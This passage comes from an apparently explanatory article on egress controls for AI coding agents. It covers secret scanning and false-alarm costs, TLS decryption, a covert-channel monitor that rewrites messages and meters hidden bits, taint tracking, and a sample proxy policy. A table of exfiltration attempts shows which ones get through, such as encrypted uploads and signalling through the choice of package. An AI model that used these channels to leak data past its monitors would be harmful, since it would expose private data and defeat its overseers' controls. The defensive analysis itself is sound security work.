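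Traffic to `model.example` is a good place to look for these matches, because when the agent opens a file, the program around the model normally sends the text to the model API. An exact match in that traffic can reveal that the agent has read a secret before the agent sends it anywhere else. The scan would miss a script that reads and encrypts the file without showing it to the model.

Pattern and entropy rules cost more to run. Suppose the company's coding agents make 10,000 requests a day and a scanner wrongly flags 0.1% of them. Both figures are illustrative. The result is

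$$10{,}000 \times 0.001 = 10$$

false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, somebody spends 100 minutes a day checking them. If a real leak happens once in 100 days and the scanner catches it, that alarm is one among about 1,001.

Blocking flagged requests is worse than logging them because a false alarm then interrupts the task. If a task takes 50 requests and the errors are independent, a scanner with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% interrupts $1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 4.9\%$ of tasks. At a rate of 1%, it interrupts about 39%. It is sensible to block exact matches, only log the other flagged requests, and read the log when something else looks wrong. A pattern rule should block requests only after a trial on the company's own traffic shows that it almost never fires by mistake.

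The other drawback of scanning is that the proxy must decrypt the agents' traffic. Anyone who breaks into the proxy can then read that traffic, and if the proxy fails to check the real server's certificate, the agents are less secure than they were without scanning. Delay is a smaller concern. Kodathala measured at most 0.03 milliseconds for a policy decision, while the model calls took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds. The policy measurement doesn't include decryption, but decryption would have to be very slow to add a noticeable delay to a model call.

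If the proxy already terminates TLS for injection and path rules, exact matching adds little overhead and is worth having. If it doesn't, those two controls should be the reason to decrypt, because a scanner alone gives too little protection against an attacker who encrypts the data. A defender can also decrypt only the traffic to hosts where it helps. An agent that reads public documentation from one listed site and holds nothing private needs neither decryption nor a scanner.

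### Rewriting messages and metering what remains

A scanner decides whether to let a message through as written. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, by Alfredo Metere, describes a system that changes the message first. It removes invisible characters, replaces look-alike letters, and standardises spacing and the order of data fields. Further stages can replace synonyms with one standard word and turn passive sentences into active ones. If the agent had encoded a key in its choice between "big" and "large", the recipient would get the same word either way. This only partly resembles Lampson's masking, because the agent still decides what the message is about.

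The monitor also gives each destination an allowance for hidden data, which refills at a fixed rate. It estimates the most hidden data each message could contain and subtracts that from the allowance. For example, a Base64 string of $n$ characters counts as up to $6n$ bits. When the allowance runs out, the monitor delays or blocks further suspicious messages.

Metere tested the design with fifteen programs that hide random bits in text, images or sound, and with decoders that tried to recover the bits. With every stage enforced, fourteen of the fifteen channels carried nothing. The other hid bits in the average brightness of each image. Closing that channel completely would have ruined the images, so the monitor limits it to 3 bits per image.

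The default setting does much less because it enforces only the stages that Metere considers safe for legitimate messages. The other stages only log what they find. It removed 60.2% of the text channels' capacity on average. Data hidden in spaces, punctuation, synonyms or Base64 got through in full, although the monitor flagged every attempt.

Metere tested his own company's product with encoders he chose himself, so the zeros show that each stage works against the trick it was built for. A table of synonyms wouldn't remove the word code described earlier, where ten ordinary words spell out the key, because that code chooses among unrelated words. Another stage, in which a language model rephrases the whole message, might remove it, but Metere didn't measure that stage because its output varies. The tests measure how much hidden data survives but not how often the rewriting damages a legitimate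 message. Even the "safe" stages risk such damage, because some of the invisible characters the monitor removes have a proper use in Persian and in emoji.

For the coding agent, the bigger difficulty is that rephrasing source code or a package name breaks it. The ledger doesn't fit well either, because an allowance large enough for one 160-bit Git commit ID is also large enough for the 103-bit key. The monitor would be more useful for the status reports an agent posts in a chat, where the exact wording rarely matters.

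### Tracking where data came from

Provenance tracking, also called taint tracking, identifies private data by its origin, whereas the content checks described so far look for it by its form. The software labels data when it enters the system, for example as "customer records", and copies the label to anything computed from that data. Before data leaves, the software checks whether a rule allows that label to go to that destination. Encrypting a file wouldn't help an attacker, because the encrypted file would inherit the original's label.

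This works in ordinary programs, where the software can follow each value from step to step. It doesn't work with a language model, which reads the customer records, the user's request and a web page together, so nobody can tell which of them a given word of its output came from. Metere calls this a flow that no tracking engine can follow. His monitor therefore labels sensitive values when they enter and looks for the same values at the exit, which is close to exact matching, and it relies on the ledger for disguised copies.

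A stricter system could give the model's whole output every label in its input. It would miss nothing that passed through the model, but once the coding agent had read one private file, the system would treat its next package search as private too and refuse it. Kenney and colleagues point to a third option, CaMeL, which derives control and data flow from the user's trusted request and checks each tool call against it. That suits tasks whose steps are clear in advance, but a coding agent usually decides what to do next after reading an error message.

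A coarser version, which labels whole environments instead of individual values, is practical today. The company did this when it separated the research agent from the source code. A proxy that can change its policy during a session could go a little further. For example, it could drop `packages.example` from the allowlist for the rest of the session once the agent opens a file of customer records. The sandbox would have to report that the file was opened, because the proxy can't detect that itself.

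### A complete policy for the coding agent

With these controls, the three-line allowlist becomes the following policy. The proxy refuses everything else, and the numbers are illustrative.

| Host | Permitted requests | Secret the proxy adds | Outgoing limit per day | Scanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `model.example` | POST to the path that generates text | the company's model key | three times normal use | block exact matches |
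| `packages.example` | GET for searches and downloads | none | 200 KB | block exact matches, log random-looking strings |
| `code.example` | fetches and uploads for one project | a key for that project only | 5 MB | decode common formats, then block exact matches |

During setup, a shorter policy allows only downloads from the last two hosts. The agent's environment has no DNS access and no route out except through the proxy, which overwrites any key the agent supplies. The code host's settings forbid public repositories.

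The next table lists some ways in which data might leave, and what this policy would do about each.

| Attempt | Control that applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Send the key to `collector.test` | allowlist | blocked, and the agent has only a placeholder |
| Put the key in a search on `packages.example` | credential injection | the registry receives the placeholder |
| Upload source code to an attacker's project on `code.example` | path rule | blocked |
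| Publish source code as a package | method rule | blocked |
| Send source code in thousands of package searches | volume limit | slowed to 200 KB a day |
| Upload a configuration file with a registered password | exact matching | blocked |
| Upload the same file after encrypting it | none | it reaches the company's private project |
| Signal one fact through the choice of package | none | a few bits leave with each download |

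The encrypted file does little harm by itself, because an outsider can't read the company's private project. It becomes a leak if somebody later makes the project public, or if the code host runs an uploaded test on a machine with open internet access. Someone reviewing the agent's changes before either happens has a fair chance of noticing an encrypted file that nobody asked for.
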